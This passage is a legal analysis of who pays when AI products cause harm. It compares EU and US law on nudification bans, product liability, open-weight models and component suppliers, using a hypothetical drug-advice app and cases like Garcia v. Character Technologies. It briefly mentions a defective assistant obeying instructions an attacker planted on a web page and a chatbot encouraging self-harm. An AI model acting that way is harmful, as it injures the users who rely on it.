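| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | $500,000 |
| Victims | May complain or go to court | May sue for damages |
| Status | In force since 2 December 2026 | On hold since 2 October 2026 |

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law was due to take effect. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, because it is an "overbroad, content-based ban". The state replied that this claim was unlikely to succeed and that xAI had shown no irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026).

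A federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend the law during the case. The judge found that the public interest favoured the state "steeply" and noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. The judge also thought a company that really feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. Neither point settles whether the law is constitutional.

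On 2 October the federal appeals court suspended the Minnesota ban anyway, as CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reported. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so there is little in it to indicate how the court will decide the appeal. Similar arguments could come up in the San Francisco suit. Lawyers quoted in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) had already warned that it might lead to wider First Amendment challenges.

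The EU also considered freedom of expression. In its recitals, it defends the ban as closely tailored because the ban has limits on realism, identity and consent, and requires only reasonable and adequate safeguards for general-purpose tools. Minnesota's rule seems to lack that last limit, which partly addresses the overbreadth objection because a company can keep offering a lawful tool if it does enough to prevent abuse.

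Meeting the EU standard may not be enough for an integrator that sells the same image app in the EU and Minnesota. If the courts revive Minnesota's law and apply it as reported, a company whose filter is good but occasionally fails might have a defence in the EU and still owe a penalty in Minnesota.

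## The EU Product Liability Directive: compensation without proof of fault

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless, a rule known as strict liability. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The EU AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but it gives an injured user no right to compensation.

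The Directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new rules cover products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products arriving after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a later update can bring an older app under the new ones if it changes the app substantially, because the Directive treats the result as a new product.

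### Which countries have passed their laws

A directive binds governments, which have to write its rules into national law. The deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Germany published it on 27 October. On 4 December, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, with no government bill before parliament.

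If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person normally can't sue a company under the Directive itself, because a directive does not impose duties on private parties. The old national law continues to apply, and judges must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. In some cases a victim can claim compensation from the state for the delay. The European Commission can also act against the government, starting with a formal notice that allows two months for a reply, as The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes for other directives.

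A German user and an Austrian user injured by the same app in January 2027 could therefore have different rights. Januschewsky advises Austrian software companies to prepare as if the new law already applied, because the Directive leaves governments little room to change its content.

### Products, defects and damage

| Term | Meaning in the Directive | In the medicine-advice example |
|---|---|---|
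| Product | Any movable item, including software, whether people install it or use it online | The app |
| Component | Any item, physical or not, or connected digital service that forms part of a product | The base model |
| Manufacturer | Whoever develops a product, has it designed or made, or sells it under their own name | The company behind the app |
| Defect | A lack of the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires | Invented answers about drugs |
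| Damage | Death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of private data | The user's injury |

Only people can claim compensation, not companies. The Directive also excludes property that the owner uses exclusively for work, and any data used even partly for work. It sets no minimum claim and no ceiling on what a manufacturer may have to pay.

The Directive does not cover pure financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would get no compensation under it. The victim of a fake nude image could claim only if it caused medically recognised psychological harm. Other laws may still help both of them.

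### Is a wrong answer a defective product?

The medicine app's user faces a more basic obstacle, because recital 13 of the Directive counts software as a product but not information, such as the content of media files and e-books. The Court of Justice of the European Union had already excluded printed health advice from the old directive in *VI v KRONE* (2021), where it held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though an Austrian had been injured by following its inaccurate advice.

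In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Berlin law professor Wagner (2026) argues that a chatbot's medical advice is also information. Wagner concludes that product liability does not apply even if the advice is grossly wrong and injures someone. Wagner accepts that the Court relied heavily on the old directive's exclusion of services, and that this argument is weaker now that the new directive covers some services. Wagner still welcomes the result, arguing that a test designed for unsafe products is poorly suited to weighing free speech against other rights.

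Others read the Directive more broadly. Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot inducing a user to self-harm as an example of harm the rules cover.

The Directive's text also gives reasons to doubt that Wagner's view extends to a specialised medicine app. It lists AI systems as software and treats live traffic data as part of a navigation system, although traffic data is information. It also applies to smoke alarms, which only warn people. An app that tells someone whether two drugs are safe together is closer to a smoke alarm than to a newspaper, because it works out a result for one person from what that person entered. If wrong results never led to liability, much medical software would be exempt, because it produces only information.

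Wagner's argument is more persuasive for a general chatbot that repeats a health tip in passing. The Court of Justice will have to decide which answers the Directive covers. If it excludes the medicine app's answers, the user's claim under the Directive fails before anyone considers the published warnings.

### Do open weights count as open-source software?

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, while the software's author is not. The official reasons for the German bill, published by the Bundestag in February 2026, confirm this.

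The medicine company therefore can't use the exemption to escape liability for its base model. The exemption determines whether the user can also sue the model's developer, and whether the company can recover any of its money.

A developer must meet two conditions to be exempt. The first is that its model is free and open-source software, which recital 14 describes as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, study, change and redistribute. Weights under the Apache or MIT licence meet most of this description, but nobody has settled what the "source code" of a model is. People edit the weights when they fine-tune a model, so a developer could argue that the weights serve as source code. However, outsiders can't fully study how a model was made without its training data. Gomes (2026) also cautions in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that "open-weight" does not necessarily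 mean open-source.

The AI Act treats some models as open even if their developers keep the training data private. A court might borrow that approach, but the product liability rules do not require it to.

The release must also fall outside any commercial activity. Charging for the software makes the release commercial, as does collecting personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Uploading software to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations are generally exempt. But a free product can still be commercial, and the Directive's example is a product from a sponsoring campaign.

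It is unclear how the exemption applies to a company that gives away weights and sells access to the same model. Januschewsky, who builds software, doubts that a business could claim the exemption for a free tool on its own website, because the business context probably matters more than the tool being free. That seems the better reading when free weights attract customers to a paid service. However, many for-profit companies contribute to open-source software, and the Directive's protection for repositories would mean little if every such company lost it.

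The table applies these conditions to releases like those described earlier, as if they had taken place after 8 December 2026.

| Release | Open-source software? | Commercial? | Could the developer be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A research group publishes a model like GPT-J under the Apache licence | Arguably | Probably not | Probably not |
| A company publishes a model like R1 under the MIT licence and sells access to it | Arguably | Probably | Yes, if a court agrees |
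| A company publishes a model under a licence like Llama's, with banned uses and a limit on users | Probably not | Probably | Probably |

The GPT-J, R1 and gpt-oss weights came out before the new rules, so their developers probably remain under the old rules, even if someone builds a new app on them. A cloud host that rents out an open model is in a different position because it charges for its service. If the app can't work without that service, the service counts as a component and the host can be liable for its defects.

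Fine-tuning can also make a builder liable as a manufacturer, because that liability applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product without the original manufacturer's consent and then supplies it commercially. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer had not foreseen and also creates or increases a danger. This test does not depend on computing power, as the AI Act's threshold does, so it could cover a brief fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals.

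### Expected safety and warnings

Because liability does not depend on fault, the injured user does not have to show that anyone at the company had read the model card, though the published safety gap is still useful as evidence.

Under Article 7, a court asks what safety the public at large is entitled to expect. It considers the product's design and presentation, its foreseeable uses and the needs of its intended users. Because the app's advertising invites people to ask about their medicines, the company would struggle to argue that nobody could expect reliable answers since everyone knows AI models make things up. The model card makes this harder still, because it shows that false answers were foreseeable in ordinary use.

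A published gap does not prove that the finished app is defective. For example, the model might get most factual questions wrong while the app takes its drug warnings from a database that pharmacists maintain. Article 7 also does not allow a court to find a defect solely because a better product exists, such as one built on a safer model.

A court normally judges a product by the safety people could expect when it left the manufacturer's control. A company that can update its app after launch still controls it, so a weakness that a tester publishes six months later can also count against the company.

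Suppose the app displays "AI can make mistakes, so ask your pharmacist" under every answer. A court would consider the warning part of the app's presentation. But under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The warning also contradicts the reason people use the app, which is to get an answer without going to a pharmacist.

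The "no information" message in the safer design described earlier would protect the user better, because it replaces a false statement instead of appearing beneath it. A contract term excluding the company's liability has no effect on the user's claim, because Article 15 forbids such exclusions.

### Getting evidence from the company

Users rarely know how an app works or what its developers found in testing. Under Article 9, a claimant who has shown that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A screenshot of the wrong answer, medical records and a model card that warns of invented facts should be enough to show plausibility.

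The user could then ask for the app's logs, its test results and the versions of the model and filters in use that day. The company may have to compile a document from records it holds. The request must be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. The company can also ask the user for evidence, such as the rest of the conversation.

Wagner points out that these rights apply only against the other party to the case. An integrator can't disclose training records it has never received, and Article 9 doesn't let the user obtain them from a developer that isn't a defendant. With an open model, the most useful evidence about the base model may therefore be what the developer and outside testers have already published.

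### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 helps a claimant who still can't prove everything. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of the following is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to provide.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

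The second presumption links compensation to the safety rules described earlier. If the app is a medical device and the company skipped the required independent assessment, the user can already rely on that breach. The user will also be able to rely on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties once those duties apply. A missing log can also trigger the presumption, but only where the law requires the product to keep one.

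Wagner finds that Articles 7 and 10 contradict each other. Under Article 7, a product that lacks the safety required by law is defective, but under Article 10 the court only presumes that it is, and the company may disprove this. The difference matters to a company that broke a safety rule but believes its product was safe anyway. Wagner expects the Court of Justice to resolve the contradiction.

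The court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect. If the app wrongly approves combining two drugs that together cause bleeding, and the user bleeds after taking both, the user has a good case for this presumption.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the user only has to show that a defect or its causal role is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require claimants to explain how an AI system works. Published test results are especially useful here because a model with a high measured error rate is a likely source of a false answer. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, expects this rule to matter most in the AI market, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*.

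The company may rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the app gave a correct warning. Even so, the DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, objected that the German bill's rules on proof would impose disproportionate bureaucracy and went further than the Directive required. Wagner considers the bill faithful to the Directive and thinks complaints about burdens on business should have gone to the EU while it was still negotiating the Directive.

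### Defences that a published gap defeats

A manufacturer can escape liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible then, regardless of what the company knew. A company can hardly use this defence when the weakness appears in the model card of its base model.

An integrator gains little from choosing a model whose card lists no safety gaps, since ordinary testing would often reveal them anyway. The defence was narrow even before AI. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully. Countries can also exclude it for particular kinds of product.

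Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably appeared after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence for defects in software, updates and connected services that remain under the manufacturer's control. The medicine company therefore can't excuse a new error by saying that the app worked at launch and a later model update broke it.

The same applies if the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, and a new version does not prove that the old one was defective. But an integrator that keeps using a model after learning of a dangerous weakness may have to pay for the resulting harm. The developer of the weights is less exposed to this liability because it has no control over the copies in other companies' apps.

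The developer has another defence that the integrator lacks. A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. If the developer advised against medical use and the company still built a medicine app without checking the answers, the developer can argue that the app's design caused the defect. The published warning supports that argument and also counts against the integrator.

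### The user's own mistakes and the developer's share

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the harm. A user who ignored a specific instruction to call a doctor, or disguised a request to get past the app's safeguards, might receive less. Trusting an ordinary answer from an app designed to give such answers is much less likely to count as fault. The manufacturer's liability also covers what is foreseeable in users' lapses of concentration and in children's behaviour.

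The actions of outsiders do not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If an attacker plants instructions on a web page and a defective assistant follows them, the injured user can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer.

When several companies are liable for the same harm, the user can claim full compensation from any one of them. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the others under national law. An exempt developer owes nothing, so the company that paid cannot recover a share from it under the Directive.

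The Directive also expressly protects agreements in which an integrator gives up its right to recover compensation from a software supplier, but only if the supplier is a small or micro enterprise. According to Wagner, the German bill relies on general freedom of contract instead, but standard terms would have to pass a fairness test under German law. It is therefore uncertain whether the disclaimer in an Apache licence would stop an integrator from recovering money from a large developer that is not exempt.

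### The medicine-advice claim from start to finish

Suppose the company launches the hypothetical app in Germany in January 2027. A user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the model generates an unfounded assurance that they are. The user takes both and needs hospital treatment. The treatment costs €8,000, the user loses €7,000 in wages, and a court values the pain and suffering at €25,000.

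The user first has to persuade the court that the app's answer is more than information. If the user succeeds, the company is clearly the manufacturer, because it developed the app and sells it under its own name. The app's advertising, the developer's warning and the missing checks all support a finding that the app was defective. The user has a screenshot, and a doctor can explain that the injury is typical of that combination.

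The company has no convincing defence. The weakness was publicly known, the company still controlled the software, and neither the warning under the answer nor the contract's exclusion clause protects it. The user was not careless in asking the app a question it was designed to answer.

The company therefore owes the full €40,000. The user would receive €32,000, and a health insurer that had paid for the treatment could claim the other €8,000 in the user's place. The user has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the right to sue normally ends ten years after the app went on the market.

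The company probably could not recover any of this from the model's developer. A non-commercial developer is exempt, and a commercial one can blame the company's design. But if a court held both liable and put the developer's share at 20%, the company could recover up to €8,000, unless a valid waiver prevented it.

If the company is outside the EU, the user can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, a logistics firm that handles physical products might be liable, but this is unlikely to help an app's user. An app store can be liable if it appears to be the seller and does not name a responsible company in the EU within a month. Wagner warns that some authorised representatives act for many foreign manufacturers and may lack the money to pay claims, and suggests compulsory insurance.

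### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

If the Court of Justice treats the app's answer as mere information, the user must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. In Germany, section 823 of the Civil Code covers careless harm to life, health, property and certain other rights. The section can also protect people when an AI product violates their reputation or image, and businesses when it damages their property.

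A published safety gap matters more in a claim based on fault, because it helps show what a careful company would have known. The user could argue that the company had been clearly warned that the model could invent facts and still sold a medicine app with no checks. A company that had tested the app thoroughly and added sensible safeguards could defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, but that defence would not be enough under the Directive.

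The European Commission had planned to make such claims easier with a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have given claimants rights to evidence and a presumption of causation in cases under national fault law. The EU has since abandoned the proposal. Wagner approves of that decision but calls it absurd that German law gives claimants access to evidence for some kinds of claim and not for others, including many that involve serious injuries. A person harmed by a chatbot's false advice could be left with neither strict liability nor the easier access to evidence that comes with it.

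### Do small integrators carry too much of the risk?

Under the Directive, a small company that builds on a free model owes full compensation for a defect, with no ceiling on the amount, even if the defect arose in training the company did not control. It may have no one to share the cost with, because the developer is exempt, disclaims liability or can blame the app's design. The Directive gives small suppliers of software special protection but has no equivalent for a small integrator that uses a large developer's model.

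The reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the injured user is the worst choice. The integrator chose the model and how to use it, earns money from the product, and can add safeguards, raise the product's price or buy insurance. It also got the model free and was told about its weaknesses in advance. If volunteers and research groups had to pay for harm in every product built on their work, many would stop publishing it.

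This reply is convincing for the medicine company, which could have avoided the injury by taking its warnings from a database, but less so for an integrator that tested its app well and still missed a rare fault in the weights. That integrator needs affordable insurance, and the Directive does not guarantee that any insurer will offer it. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance. Until then, a small company that can't get cover for a medicine app would be wise to choose a less dangerous product.

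## United States law: component makers, product makers and negligence

The United States has no national product liability law like the EU's Directive. Each state has its own rules, which judges have mostly developed case by case. Judges often draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of these rules published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement binds a state's courts only where they have adopted it.

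An injured user can usually sue in strict product liability, which works much as it does in the EU, or in negligence, where the user must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The base model could count as a component of the finished product, as in the EU, but American law has a rule that often protects component suppliers.

### The component-parts rule

In 1996 McArthur Davis, who worked at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis, reached into a metal press to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand. The press, made by Komatsu, had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when anything interrupts it. But another company had designed the line to Sharp's specifications, and the layout put a robot in the beam's path, so the line could run only with the light curtain switched off.

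A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu because the press had not been unreasonably dangerous when it left Komatsu's factory. On appeal, federal judges asked Tennessee's highest court whether the state had a special rule for components. The Supreme Court of Tennessee, in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), answered that it did and adopted section 5 of the Restatement. Under section 5, a commercial supplier of a component is liable for harm from the finished product in either of these situations:

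- The component was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Without this limit, suppliers would have to hire experts to check products they had no role in developing. A supplier may have taken a substantial part if it designed the component specially for the product or helped decide which component to use. Following the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough by itself.

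A developer that publishes a model's weights and never hears of the medicine-advice app has taken no part in the app's design. General instructions for using the model are probably just technical advice. The developer would be at more risk of liability if it sent engineers to adapt the model for the app.

### Is a flawed model a sound component?

Komatsu's press worked properly, but a base model that answers most short factual questions wrongly is harder to call sound. The component parts rule does not protect suppliers of defective components. According to the notes to California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a component can be defective because of its manufacture, its design or a missing warning.

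The developer's best defence is that the danger came from the company's choice of use. Under the Restatement, a supplier need not warn of dangers that arise only because a sophisticated buyer uses a component for a special purpose for which it is unsuitable. A model that invents facts can still be useful for drafting emails, and the developer advised against medical use. This defence is good against a claim by the medicine app's user, but weaker for a flaw that would be dangerous in almost any chat product, such as a tendency to encourage suicidal users.

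Developers might also compare model weights with raw materials. Under the Restatement, a basic material such as sand or kerosene cannot have a defective design, so the manufacturer that misuses it is to blame. But a model, unlike sand, is designed. Its developer chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and can postpone a release. A model with known dangers is more like asbestos, a raw material that is hazardous in itself.

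Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2025 decision in which a Missouri appeals court treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, although it allowed negligence claims against them to continue. The medicine app's user might therefore have a strict liability claim in one state but not in another.

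### Design defects

California has two tests for a defective design, which the Supreme Court of California set out in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). A design fails the consumer-expectations test if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. It fails the risk-benefit test if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Under California's jury instructions for this test, once the user shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how likely and serious the harm was, and whether a safer design was feasible at a reasonable cost.

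Both tests suit the medicine app. People who ask it about combining two drugs expect a reliable answer. Using the drug-interaction database described earlier would be a feasible, safer design, and the company would have to explain why it let the model write the warnings instead.

The base model is harder to judge, because developers have not found a way to train a model that never invents facts. A user might have better evidence about the model's failure to refuse harmful requests if a fair published test showed that similar models refused them far more often.

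Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that asking a jury to imagine "an alternative design" may distract it from whether the developer tested the model enough, because developers find a model's weights through automated trial and error rather than designing them. This is less of a problem for an integrator's system prompt, filters and sources, because people chose them deliberately.

### Failure to warn and informed buyers

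William Webb's case shows how courts divide responsibility when both the supplier and the manufacturer know of a danger. In the 1970s Webb handled pipes made by Johns-Manville, the country's largest manufacturer of asbestos products. The pipes contained traces of an especially toxic kind of asbestos, and Webb later developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric, which had brokered sales of the raw asbestos, argued that it had no duty to warn a buyer as knowledgeable as Johns-Manville.

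The jury found Special Electric liable for negligence and failure to warn, but not for a design defect. It assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric, 49% to Johns-Manville and 33% to others. The trial judge still entered judgment for Special Electric. An appeals court held that this was wrong, and the Supreme Court of California agreed.

A supplier can meet its duty to warn by warning the buyer adequately or by selling to a sufficiently knowledgeable buyer. In both cases, it must also reasonably rely on the buyer to warn the people who use the finished product. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and how feasible it is to warn users directly.

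A model card can serve as the warning to the buyer. The developer of an open model cannot contact the users of other companies' apps, which makes it more reasonable to rely on those companies to warn them. But the developer doesn't know who will download the weights, so it can hardly assume that every buyer is an expert. A model card that specifically warned of invented facts and advised against medical use would protect the developer better than a general disclaimer like those Chae and colleagues criticised. Even a good warning does not necessarily defeat a claim that the model's design was defective.

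The medicine company can't use the same defence against its own customers, because the developer warned the company, not them. It also can't skip testing the model just because the developer is reputable. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), which Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints, New York's highest court held Buick responsible for a defective wheel that it had bought from a reputable supplier. As the maker of the finished car, Buick should have put the wheel through "ordinary and simple tests". Asking the medicine app's model about well-known dangerous drug combinations before launch would be such a test.

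### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on whether an AI app is a product came from a lawsuit that Megan Garcia brought against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in April 2023, when he was 14. Garcia alleged that he became dependent on the app and withdrew from ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

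In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage she had to accept Garcia's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death.

Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. Garcia had complained about both what the characters wrote and design choices, including human mannerisms and the lack of age checks, reporting tools and a way to exclude indecent content. Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

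The judge also found a plausible duty of care, because the defendants had released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control. An integrator that runs its own app has that control, while a developer of open weights has it mainly before release.

### The component claim against Google

Character Technologies' founders developed a language model called LaMDA at Google before leaving to start the company. In August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion. Goldman describes this history in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* and lists the allegations that kept Google in the case as a component maker.

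Conway rejected the claim that Google had supplied a component merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA's that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had provided cloud computing without which the product would not have existed. Conway found that these allegations could show that a component was defective and that Google had substantially participated in integrating it.

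A separate claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm also survived. Garcia alleged that Google knew the product was defective because its own employees had studied the dangers of its models. Google's cloud services also seemed tailored to Character Technologies' needs, unlike a service that anyone can use. Google's spokesperson told reporters that the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it", according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

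The ruling doesn't settle what the developer of an open model owes, because Character.AI's model was not an open download and Google had refused its engineers' request to release LaMDA to the public. The ruling's passage on public technology gives such a developer some support, but an integrator that downloads weights receives the developer's finished work and runs it inside its own product. A court could reasonably treat releasing weights as supplying a component, even though it would not treat publishing a method that way.

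In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four related ones before any higher court had reviewed these points. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case, and other judges can adopt or reject it.

### Decisions and complaints in 2026

Two decisions in the summer of 2026 dealt with AI more directly than most, but neither was about product liability. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by Google's AI. The ruling allows the case to proceed but does not decide whether Google is liable.

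According to a post in Techdirt's *negligence* archive, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in August on the use of AI agents under the federal hacking law. It held that when an agent does the work, a person, not the agent, "accesses" the computer. That leaves the harder question of which person, since several people may have built, configured and instructed the agent.

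The cases closest to the medicine app are still complaints. In one, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's health advice for a delay in seeking care before a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*).

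On 14 October eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse it of making unfounded safety claims, and cite dangerous medical advice as one example of harm (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An integrator that advertises its app as safe after reading contrary test results would risk a similar suit.

OpenAI contests liability in these cases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That defence suits an unpredictable crime better than a wrong medical answer that the model's developer had warned about.

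In all these ChatGPT cases, the same company developed the model and sold the product. The cases may establish what a chatbot company owes its users, but they are unlikely to show how to divide the loss between an open model's developer and an integrator.

### Rite Aid and the use of technology with known limits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company without waiting for an injured customer to win in court. It enforces a federal ban on unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC case most similar to the sale of a product with a published safety gap is its December 2023 action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain.

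Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. After a match, employees might follow customers, search them or call the police. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that these were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

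Rite Aid had bought the technology from outside vendors. One vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy or reliability, much as an Apache licence does for model weights. The FTC still alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions, most of which have an equivalent for an integrator.

| What the FTC alleged Rite Aid failed to do | Equivalent for the medicine-advice company |
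|---|---|
| Ask the vendors about accuracy tests, or test the system before using it | Read the developer's results and test the app on known drug interactions |
| Keep poor-quality photos out of the database | Keep unreliable documents out of the approved sources |
| Train employees to expect false matches | Train reviewers to recognise plausible but wrong answers |
| Track false matches after launch | Check samples of real answers and record the error rate |

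The settlement order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the photos and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It had to introduce safeguards, including testing, staff training and monitoring, for any other automated system that uses biometric data to track customers or flag them as security risks. It also had to stop using such a system if it couldn't control the system's risks. The order required Rite Aid to notify customers and investigate their complaints, but not to compensate them.

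Rite Aid disputed the FTC's allegations and described the system as a pilot it had ended years earlier. It settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. Rite Aid used the technology in its own stores, which makes it closer to a deployer than an integrator. Still, the case shows that a supplier's disclaimer can count against the buyer, because it gives the buyer a reason to test.

### AB 316, the AI LEAD Act and pre-emption

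California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The medicine company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the model invented an answer by itself. It can still argue that the answer didn't cause the injury, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law doesn't create a new duty to test or filter.

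In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court for product liability, on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. A company that deploys someone else's system could be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. That might apply to a company that deployed a model for medicine against the developer's advice. States could keep stronger protections.

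The bill appears not to have become law. In August 2026, Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* called the Take It Down Act, which concerns intimate images, the main federal law specific to AI so far. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that there was "complete political gridlock in Washington".

Congress could also pre-empt (override) state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge certain state AI laws and called for a national framework to override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal AB 316 or state tort law by itself. A federal statute that overrode them could also affect the companion-chatbot laws described earlier, depending on its exceptions.

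### Should developers of open models be immune?

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues that developers who give their software away still owe due care, even if they act generously and benefit the public, and that liability shouldn't depend on how open a model is. Choi traces the common assumption that these developers can't be sued for harm their software causes to charitable immunity, a now discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. On this view, whether a release counts as "open source" would matter much less in the United States than it does in the EU.

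Ramakrishnan also thinks developers should owe a duty of care, but doubts product liability is the best way to impose it. Product liability covers the commercial sale or distribution of products. If a company gives away weights to increase demand for something it sells, the release is arguably commercial. Without such a motive, product liability almost certainly doesn't apply. Negligence would still apply unless a court made an exception on public policy grounds.

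Extending product liability to every free release could have unwelcome effects. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hobbyist who builds a free app on a defective open model. Product liability normally applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so the hobbyist could be liable along with the model's developer. Under negligence law, a court would instead ask what precautions each should reasonably have taken.

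Negligence also lets a court consider the public benefits of a release. Ramakrishnan argues that stricter liability might discourage developers from sharing useful models. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Injured people would then have to prove carelessness while the industry's standards of care are still developing.

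Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would go further and give developers immunity from certain claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI products, provided that the developers publish model cards and specifications. The bill would reward disclosure and leave professionals to check the output. It would not cover the medicine app, because consumers use it without a professional. With a transcription tool like Nabla's, safety would depend heavily on doctors noticing errors, which has not proved a dependable safeguard.

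The best argument for a shield is Ramakrishnan's warning that developers may avoid investigating or publishing risks if the results could become evidence against them. The informed-buyer rule partly offsets this disincentive, because a specific warning can protect the developer that gives it. Complete immunity would remove the fear of publishing results, but also much of the financial reason to reduce the risks. Ramakrishnan prefers regulation before release, with the government or independent experts checking that developers investigate the dangers properly.

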